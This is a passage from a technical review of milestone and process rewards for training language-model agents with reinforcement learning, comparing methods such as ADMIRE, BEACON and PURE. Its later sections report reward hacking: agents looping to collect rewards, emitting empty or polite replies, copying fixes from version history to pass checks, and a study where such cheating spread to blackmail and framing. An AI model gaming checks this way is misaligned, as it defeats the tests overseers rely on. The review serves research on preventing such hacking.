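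| Milestone lists | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, fixed | 28.4% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| From the 7B model's training, fixed | 27.6% | not tested | 54.4% | not tested |
| Revised during training | 31.0% | 44.0% | 57.6% | 61.1% |

In the paper's own results, fixed human milestone lists did better than revised milestones on MobileMiniWob++ with the larger model, contrary to the paper's claim that revision did better in all settings. Averaged over the two benchmarks, revision was ahead by only 0.4 points for the larger model and 2.3 points for the smaller one.

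The differences are also small in absolute terms. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, each model solved two more with fixed human lists than with outcome reward alone, and revising the lists added another three. On MobileMiniWob++, results with human and revised lists differed by about two tasks out of 92.

The smaller model solved 36 tasks with lists that changed during its own training, but 32 with lists from the larger model. If revision helps because it leads to better routes, the larger model's lists should have worked at least as well, since they came from a more capable agent. Revision may help partly because it keeps the milestones close to what the agent already does. In that case, the revised lists would still reward path fidelity, but to a newer path. A difference of four tasks is too small to settle this.

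Zheng and colleagues also counted how often the agent matched each of four milestones while learning to delete a note in an app. With a fixed list, the agent often matched the first two milestones but matched the last two much less. With a revised list, it kept matching all four until late in training. They infer that the agent had drifted from the fixed route and so lost the reward halfway through the task. This is plausible, but a list that follows the agent's behaviour will match it more often, whether or not the behaviour is good. ADMIRE's detector also has to match milestones in order, so a badly worded third milestone would produce the same low counts for the last two. The paper reports these counts for only one task.

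### Matching a growing set of successes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward the agent directly for resembling earlier successes. For each step, they compare how often that action in that state occurred in successful runs, w⁺, and in failed runs, w⁻, at the same point in the run:

reward = outcome reward + λ × log(w⁺/w⁻).

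The logarithm is limited to the range from −β to β. A step that is four times as common in successes as in failures adds about 1.39λ to the reward. A step that no successful run has taken subtracts λβ, the largest possible penalty, even if no failed run has taken it either.

This is close to a formal measure of path fidelity. Without the limits, the expected extra reward is λ times the difference between two divergences. The first measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions differ from those in failed runs, and the second makes the same comparison with successful runs.

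Even so, Tsao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, any policy that earns the most under this reward also succeeds whenever success is possible. Once the agent makes a move that rules out success, it enters states that no successful run visited at that point, so it earns the minimum at every step from then on. Had it gone on to succeed instead, it would have earned at least the minimum at each of those steps, plus 1 for the outcome. Success therefore always earns more, whatever λ and β are and whichever runs the designer has collected. The proof requires determinism because a lucky success could otherwise make a risky action look safe.

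The guarantee covers whether the agent succeeds, but not how. The theorem counts a success as 1 whenever it occurs within the time limit, so the door and the window are equally good. If every earlier success used the door, each step towards the window earns −λβ, like a step into the cellar. The door then has the higher total however small λ is. But suppose the agent gets out through the window once. That run joins the successes, and since no failed run has taken those steps, each of them now earns the maximum. The agent has to find the window in spite of the reward, but one find is enough to change it. (In practice, Tsao and colleagues train a network to distinguish steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones, so the change would be less abrupt.)

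The researchers tested the method on robots that could already do some of each task. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where initial success ranged from 1% to 55%, robots learned faster with the method than with outcome reward alone or several other shaping methods, and final success was above 80%. A real robot arm also exceeded 80% at moving an object into a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With outcome reward alone, the arm failed to improve at the first two tasks. The faster learning came with narrower behaviour, as one would expect. When the researchers mapped where the robot went during training in one simulated task, its visits quickly concentrated around the regions that successful runs had used.

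One competing method used only the successes from before training began, and it did worse. Tsao and colleagues conclude from this that the set of successes has to keep growing. However, the competing method also treated all later runs, including successful ones, as examples of what to avoid. An agent that discovered the window would have learned to avoid it, which is worse than getting no credit for it. When the researchers started two simpler tasks with 200 successful demonstrations, a similar method with a fixed set of successes performed essentially as well as theirs. Updating the set seems to matter most when the early successes are few or come from a weak agent.

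### Keeping several routes at once

ADMIRE's revision replaces one route with another. A designer could instead keep both, as ProgRM does by storing several recipes for a task. ProgRM's experiments don't compare using several recipes with using one, so they don't show how much the additional recipes contribute.

MileGPO takes its milestones from all the successful runs in a group, and an agent can earn credit for nearing one milestone without having reached the others, which leaves room for several routes. But Qian and colleagues score a state partly by the share of successful runs that visited it, which puts new routes at a disadvantage. The states along a new route would score higher as more successful runs used it, so the reward mostly reinforces what the agent already does.

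### Reducing the weight of the milestones

Another possible remedy is to make the bonuses small. In the shortcut calculation, the window run keeps the highest return of the three only if the key and door bonuses are each less than about 0.045, half the limit that applies when the slower door run is the only alternative. Zheng and colleagues varied the starting weight of ADMIRE's milestone reward and found that success rose and then fell as the weight increased. For the larger model on AndroidWorld, success was 39.7% at a weight of 0 and peaked at 44.0% at 0.3. On MobileMiniWob++, it peaked at 63.3% at 0.45. Success was lower again on both benchmarks at 0.9, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the milestone rewards had begun to overshadow the task itself.

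Under ADMIRE's formula for the total reward, a step in a failed run can earn more reward than a step in a successful one when the milestone reward has a weight of 0.9. In a failed run, the milestone reward is at most 1.5, which requires that the agent has matched every milestone on the list and that the current step is a perfect match. Multiplied by 0.9, this gives 1.35, while a step in a successful run that matches no milestone earns 1.

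This probably doesn't explain the decline. The overlap begins at a weight of two-thirds, but performance on AndroidWorld was still high at a weight of 0.75. Only steps that match a milestone can exceed 1, and it seems reasonable to reward those even in a failed run. ADMIRE also reduces the weight by 1% each epoch, so a starting weight of 0.9 falls below two-thirds after 30 epochs.

Two other effects of a large weight could matter more. First, it makes the difference in reward between wandering and succeeding much smaller. An agent that wanders after taking the key and opening the door earns 0.2 per step at a weight of 0.3 but 0.6 at a weight of 0.9. Second, it increases the reward advantage of the listed route. In a successful run, a step that matches a milestone with a similarity of 0.9 earns 1.27 at the lower weight and 1.81 at the higher one, while each step through the window earns 1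 at either weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Fading the reward during training is meant to guide the agent strongly at first and give it more freedom later. If the bonuses for the key and the door start at 0.2 and shrink by 1% per epoch, the window becomes the best route again after about 150 epochs. By then, however, the agent may have stopped trying anything but the door, and fading the bonuses doesn't make it explore other routes.

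ADMIRE did no worse without fading, perhaps because it updated its milestone lists as the agent improved. Fading should be more useful with fixed lists, since the reward might otherwise keep the agent on an outdated route until the end of training, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### Potentials built from demonstrations

With an exact potential, even a reward for following one particular route leaves the best policy unchanged. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, used this to learn from demonstrations without assuming that they were good. Their potential for taking action a in state s is

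Φ(s, a) = the largest value of exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ),

where s_d ranges over the states in which the demonstrator took the same action, and σ sets how far the influence of each example reaches. The potential is 1 when the agent does exactly what the demonstrator did and falls towards 0 as the states become less similar. If the demonstrator never took that action, it is 0.

Brys and colleagues tested this on a version of the video game Super Mario, with demonstrators of very different ability. A poorly trained agent averaged 962 points, a simple hand-written program 1,250, a human player 1,924 and a nearly optimal agent 2,619. Each learner saw a single run by one of them. With every demonstrator, the potential did at least as well as the other methods, and even a run by the worst demonstrator made learning much faster than it was without a demonstration. In this game, they used the potential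 only to set the learner's starting values, which worked better than also giving shaping rewards.

Longer demonstrations weren't always better. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, the demonstrator made a random move 5% of the time. The potential worked well with short demonstrations, but with the longest, of up to 4,096 steps, it did worse than methods that first summarized the demonstration in a decision tree. The tree smoothed out the random moves, while the potential included each one as an example to follow. A key-and-door potential built this way would likewise draw the agent to the drawer and the cupboard. The window would remain the best route, but the agent might take longer to find it.

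The potential that Paul and colleagues use also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it is zero in states unlike any that the experts visited. An agent that makes progress and then enters such a state immediately loses its credit for that progress, and regains it only when it returns to familiar states or finishes the task. This gives a learner that reacts mainly to immediate rewards a reason to stay close to the experts' paths.

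Later work varies what the potential measures. *D-Shape* (2022) needs only one demonstration, possibly a poor one, and no record of the demonstrator's actions. It gives the agent the demonstration's next state as a goal and uses the negative distance to that goal as the potential. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) trains a generative model on the demonstrations to produce the potential, so that robots can treat the demonstrations as advice instead of a constraint. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) builds on the method of Brys and colleagues to train an agent that searches for trading formulas.

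None of this is easy to apply to language-model agents trained with GRPO, because an exact potential adds nothing when the algorithm compares whole runs. Some recent work outside that field also lacks the guarantee. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a simulated car to escape from slow traffic and adds a constant 2 to the reward whenever the car takes the demonstrator's action. The method aims to surpass an imperfect demonstrator, but it never cancels the bonus. In the key-and-door task, a bonus of even 0.03 for each of the eight demonstrated steps would make the door route earn more reward than the window route.

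Another approach is to learn what made some runs better than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes an earlier method, T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked roughly by quality and can outperform the best of them. Given a slow run through the door and a faster one, such a method might learn that speed matters and favour the window before any run has used it. But two runs usually differ in more than speed, and the method could just as easily learn to avoid drawers.

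## How milestone rewards are hacked, and what prevents it

An agent can earn milestone rewards without getting better at the task. It may reach real milestones but never finish the task. The detector may give it credit for milestones it hasn't reached. Or the "successful" runs that supplied the milestones may have involved cheating, in which case the agent earns rewards for repeating the cheat.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit a flawed environment. The designer has to address the first kind by changing what earns reward, and the second by fixing bugs or enforcing rules that were only implicit. The distinction is fuzzy, but it helps in choosing a remedy. Looping and false credit mostly come from faults in the reward, while cheated successes mostly come from faults in the environment, which no change to the milestone rule will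 repair.

### Real milestones, no finish

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle near its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described a similar case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Their agent played a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The targets seem to be reasonable signs of progress, since a boat that races normally hits them on its way. But the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored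 about 20% higher than human players on average.

Every target the boat hit was real. Rewarding each one only once would have ended the loop, but the boat would still have had no incentive to cross the finish line.

### BEACON without its outcome term

When Wang, Yan and colleagues trained an agent with BEACON but without the comparison of final outcomes, the agent's success rate fell to 23.4% on ALFWorld but only to 67.9% on WebShop. Before training, the same model succeeds about 4% of the time on ALFWorld and 5% on WebShop, so the agent learned most of what it needed for shopping from milestones alone, but little of what it needed for household tasks.

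The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the milestones track success. A WebShop agent that keeps reaching milestones is usually close to a correct purchase, whereas an ALFWorld agent can reach them in ways that lead to failure later. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many milestones the 23.4% agent reached, so we can't tell whether it hacked the reward by reaching many and still failing, or reached few because the training worked badly.

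BEACON's formula suggests one specific way to hack it. The published algorithm counts every step at which the check returns 1, with no rule against counting the same milestone twice. Suppose two runs both take the key at step 2. One opens the door at step 5. The other drops the key at step 3 and picks it up again at step 4. BEACON matches milestones by their order in the run, so it compares picking up the key again with opening the door. With a milestone reward of 1, the credit is:

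| Run | Credit for each step after taking the key | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the key and takes it again | −0.013, +0.037 | +0.024 |
| Walks to the door and opens it | −0.060, −0.013, +0.037 | −0.036 |

The loop does better because it reaches its second "milestone" sooner. An ALFWorld agent can likewise put an object down and pick it up again in two steps, and it has up to 30 steps per run, compared with 15 on WebShop. It is unknown whether the agent did this, and the code may exclude repeats even though the pseudocode doesn't.

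The outcome term discourages such loops in a group with both successes and failures. If one run in eight succeeds, every step in a failed run gets about −0.38, which far outweighs the few hundredths gained by looping. But in groups where every run fails, which is where milestones were supposed to help most, the outcome term is zero and does not discourage looping, so only the milestone comparison remains.

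### Useful steps and an unfinished film

Keeping the outcome reward isn't always enough. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The agent had to choose, order or trim shots, or add sound and transitions. Its outcome reward depended on the finished work. In some versions, a language model also scored every turn, and this process reward had half the weight of the outcome reward.

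These are step scores, not milestones, but the agent failed in the same way as the boat. The judge's scores encouraged it to look at more footage and reason at greater length, both of which can help an editor. After about 30 of the 50 training updates, the process reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence until it reached its limit on turns or text.

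| Training | Average task score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus step scores, faded to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The agent couldn't raise its process reward just by taking more turns. The method compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, so the credit at each turn averages to zero across attempts. A likelier explanation is that the judge gave a higher score for looking at the footage again than for handing in the work, but the researchers didn't test this.

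Fading the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 removed most of the problem and kept some of the benefit. On the longest tasks, which involve sound and transitions, the score was 0.293 with fading and 0.201 with outcome reward alone. On the other three kinds of task, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.568 and 0.559. However, Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the scores after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, which a designer facing a new task wouldn't know.

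### What stops loops and early stops

Rewarding each milestone only once stops an agent from repeating it for more reward, and rewarding milestones in a fixed order stops the agent from collecting the easy ones and skipping the rest. ADMIRE's pointer is supposed to enforce both rules. But in Zheng and colleagues' published pseudocode, the pointer stays on the last milestone after the agent has matched it, so repeating the action matches it again and increases the count of milestones reached.

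Take a list of three milestones that ends with tapping "Save", and suppose each match has a similarity of 0.9. An agent taps "Save" in a run that has already gone wrong, and then taps it six more times. At the starting weight of 0.3, the last tap earns

0.3 × (9/3 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 1.04.

An ordinary step in a successful run earns 1. Steps in failed runs earn at most 0.45, but only if the count can't exceed the length of the list. Capping the count and moving the pointer past the end would enforce this limit. The paper doesn't mention any agent exploiting an uncapped count, and the actual code may differ.

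An exact potential prevents the agent from gaining extra reward by looping or stopping early, and it is the only one of these remedies with a general proof. But it adds no learning signal when GRPO compares whole runs.

One-time milestone bonuses don't prevent an agent from stopping early. Once it has collected every milestone it can easily reach, it gains nothing by continuing unless finishing earns more reward. The designer therefore has to keep the outcome reward and make it large enough relative to the milestone reward, as MiRA's tests with larger milestone weights showed.

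### Credit for milestones the agent never reached

To test ADMIRE's detector, Zheng and colleagues hand-labelled 500 pairs of milestones and action descriptions, about half of which were true matches. The detector, which compares the meaning of the two texts, was right 81.3% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time. The detector judged all the pairs in 11 seconds, while GPT-4o took 780. The researchers also used these pairs to choose the similarity threshold, so the detector's accuracy on new pairs is probably a little lower.

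An accuracy of 81.3% means about 94 mistakes in 500. The paper doesn't report how many were false matches and how many were missed ones. False matches matter more for reward hacking, and they accumulate because the program checks every step of a run against the next milestone. If 5% of unrelated steps matched by mistake, ten such steps would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false match. The pointer limits the damage, since a mistake counts only if it involves the next milestone on the list.

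A more serious weakness is that the detector is given only a description of the action, not the screen. The agent outputs a reason and a command, such as a tap at certain coordinates, and the paper doesn't specify whether the agent or another program turns this output into the description. If the agent writes it, it could earn credit by describing whatever it does in the milestone's words. Training would encourage this, because the size of the reward depends on how similar the description is to the milestone.

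The description can be wrong without any such learning. Zheng and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o for the process reward include an example in which the description says the agent clicks "Add", but the screenshot shows that the tap landed on "delete". GPT-4o is supposed to reject this step, but ADMIRE's text detector would accept it as a match for "click Add".

Checking the result of an action, as BEACON does on ALFWorld, avoids this problem. Such checks are harder to write for a phone, where the program may have to look inside each app.

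### How often reward models accept failures

*PROGRM* measures false credit directly by comparing each reward model's verdict on 150 test runs with the environment's own. The paper reports false positives as a share of all runs. The last column below recalculates them as a share of failed runs, which better shows how often a failed run passes.

| Reward model | Failures accepted, share of all runs | Failures accepted, share of failed runs |
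|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 22.0% | 53% (33 of 62) |
| ProgRM with extracted recipes | 7.3% | 18% (11 of 61) |
| ProgRM with the environment's milestones | 1.3% | 4% (2 of 57) |

The number of failures differs between rows, and each matches the number of tasks failed by the agent trained with that model, so each reward model seems to have scored the agent it had trained. The outcome model marked more than half of its own agent's failures as successes. This would happen if the agent had learned to exploit the model, but it could also happen if the model was poor from the start. The researchers don't report the false-positive rate before training, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

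Some evidence suggests that false credit did harm. In 51 of the test tasks, the agent has to act within an article, such as by bookmarking or rating it. After imitation, it succeeded on 43. Further training with the outcome model reduced this to 40 and training with extracted recipes reduced it to 42, while training with the environment's milestones raised it to 45. The new failures included the mistaken thumbs-downs mentioned earlier, which the outcome model also sometimes scored highly. The differences are only a few tasks and could be due to chance, but they are in the expected direction.

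### Adding up step scores or taking the worst

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied how agents hack a process reward model in mathematics. They trained the reward model on human judgments of individual solution steps, then used its scores to train language models on about 8,000 problems. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. It credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives the steps after it 0.

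The scores in this example are invented:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a plan | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Makes a mistake in the algebra | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| States the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the plan more likely and the algebra less likely. The researchers' models learned to describe how they would solve a problem without solving it. The minimum instead penalises everything that led to the mistake, much as a wrong final answer would. With the minimum, adding more well-scored planning also can't raise the total.

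Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. Training with the minimum and no answer checks raised the average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% reached by checking every answer and using no step scores.

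But the minimum only delayed the hacking. At around step 270, the process reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without any information about whether more will follow, so it didn't penalize a polite opening. The table shows why the minimum can't prevent this. A solution that stops after restating the problem has a worst score of 0.5, which is higher than the −0.4 it would get by attempting the algebra.

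Training remained stable when the researchers combined the minimum with answer checks on a tenth of the problems, and the average score rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that last gain came from one small test, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, while the average across the other four tests rose by less than a point. The better evidence for checking answers is that empty replies no longer took over.

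Taking the minimum reward across steps wouldn't work for milestones, because most steps earn nothing and the minimum would be 0 for almost any run. But rewarding each milestone only once has a similar effect, since it also limits how much reward the agent can gain by adding steps. It also has the same weakness, because the agent can still stop early.

### Milestones taken from a cheat

Milestone extraction relies on the outcome check to identify successful runs. In software tasks, agents often pass that check by finding the answer instead of working it out. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that looked up the correct fix in a project's version history, or copied a finished implementation from a folder left over from an earlier build. Some of these runs earned reward during training. In an example from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an agent that had to repair a testing library installed a newer version,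 which already contained the fix, and read the code.

Such leaks are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run, although the environments had been checked before it started. One widely used set of tasks had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another had left the solution in the version history.

The following example of a program extracting milestones from these runs is inferred from how the methods work, not from an experiment. Suppose that in four of eight attempts at a repair, the agent reads the fix in the version history and passes, while in the other four it tries to make the repair honestly and fails. MileGPO would give the state "has read the fix" an excess success rate of 0.5 and a coverage of 1. Before connectivity is taken into account, its score would be 1.5, the highest possible in a group with four successes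 and above the 1.30 for taking the key in the earlier example. MileGPO's later corrections wouldn't help, because they filter out events that merely accompany success, like looking at the map, and reading the fix causes the success that the checker records.

ADMIRE could be just as vulnerable. Cheating often takes fewer steps, and GPT-4o's instructions don't tell it to check whether a run was legitimate, so it might treat a cheat as a better run and revise the milestone list to match. The list could become "open the version history, copy the fix, run the tests". An agent that opened the history but failed to copy the fix would then earn partial credit, so milestones could reinforce failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. If someone later removed the history, the list would keep rewarding agents for looking for it until a legitimate success led to a revision.

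BEACON and MiRA are less exposed because their milestones don't come from successful runs. However, MiRA trains its potential critic on runs that another model has labeled successful, and those labels can be wrong.

A flawed success can also do a lot of damage quickly. In one experiment, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward. At step 361, some extremely repetitive answers began to pass the automatic correctness check, and training collapsed within five updates. When they gave zero reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

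### Protecting the outcome check

If the outcome check catches a cheat, the run counts as a failure and can't supply milestones. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) provides some evidence that checks can catch cheats. In 1,300 attempts at very long software tasks, agents submitted work containing a clear bypass of the checker 132 times (about 10%), and none of those submissions earned any reward. But an audit can count only the bypasses that are detected, so both figures would omit a cheat that left no trace.

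MiMo-V2.6 used an agent to attack its environments, closed the leaks the agent found, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit. Maco-RL removed version histories, leftover builds and spare copies of the code, and restored the protected test files so that agents couldn't tamper with them. Avalon-M1 kept auditing during training, because agents trying to maximise reward find faults that earlier checks missed.

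Readable milestones offer another safeguard, because a person who finds "open the version history, copy the fix" on a list can see at once that something is wrong and check the runs it came from. But this only helps if someone reads the lists before they are used in training.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

Agents that learn to cheat on one task may also behave worse on others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. An honest solution would usually fail, but the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. The instructions hinted at these tricks.

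The researchers then tested the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its owners from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The model's misbehaviour in these situations increased as it learned to cheat on the coding tests, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Fixing the faults in the coding environment also kept misbehaviour low.

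Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the spread, although the model still cheated on the coding problems. When the model was instead trained beforehand on documents with a similar message, it described cheating more favourably but ended up more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment, and they mention another group that found no measurable benefit from the instruction.

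According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training on harmless hacks led models to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that models can learn a general habit of optimising whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards, and that this habit persists when the loophole changes.

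None of these experiments used milestone rewards. It isn't clear that learning to drop a key and pick it up again would make an agent more willing to blackmail anyone. Milestones taken from a cheating run are a greater concern, because they would reward much the same behaviour as the coding experiments did, and would do so on more of the runs.

### Do milestones resist hacking better than step scores?

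Zheng and colleagues present milestones as a way to get frequent feedback without the reward hacking that affects process rewards. There is good reason to expect this, because a program that rewards each milestone only once can give at most three rewards for a list of three, while a judge can approve any number of useless steps. An event such as "the door is open" is also easier to check than the quality of a step.

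These advantages come from the limit on rewards and the accuracy of the check. A milestone reward without these features loses the advantages, and a step score can have some of these features, as PURE shows. ADMIRE's detector and MiRA's potential critic are learned models, so they can make mistakes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every added shaping reward gives the agent something new to exploit, which applies to milestones too.

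ADMIRE's experiments don't test the claim, because the paper reports no measure of hacking for either milestones or process rewards. Agents trained with milestones succeeded more often than agents trained with a process reward, but that could happen for many reasons. The process-reward agents beat the untrained models in all four comparisons, so if they were hacking the reward, they still improved overall.

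*PROGRM* measures how often its reward models accept failures, but compares them with outcome models, not step scores. MiRA's developers counted loops and wrong results, which can be signs of hacking but can have other causes. The BEACON paper doesn't measure hacking directly either, but it tracks the share of runs that reach a milestone and then fail. This share should rise during training if agents are learning to collect milestones instead of finishing, but with the full method it had fallen to 13% by the end. The paper doesn't report the same figure for the version without the outcome term, where hacking was most likely.
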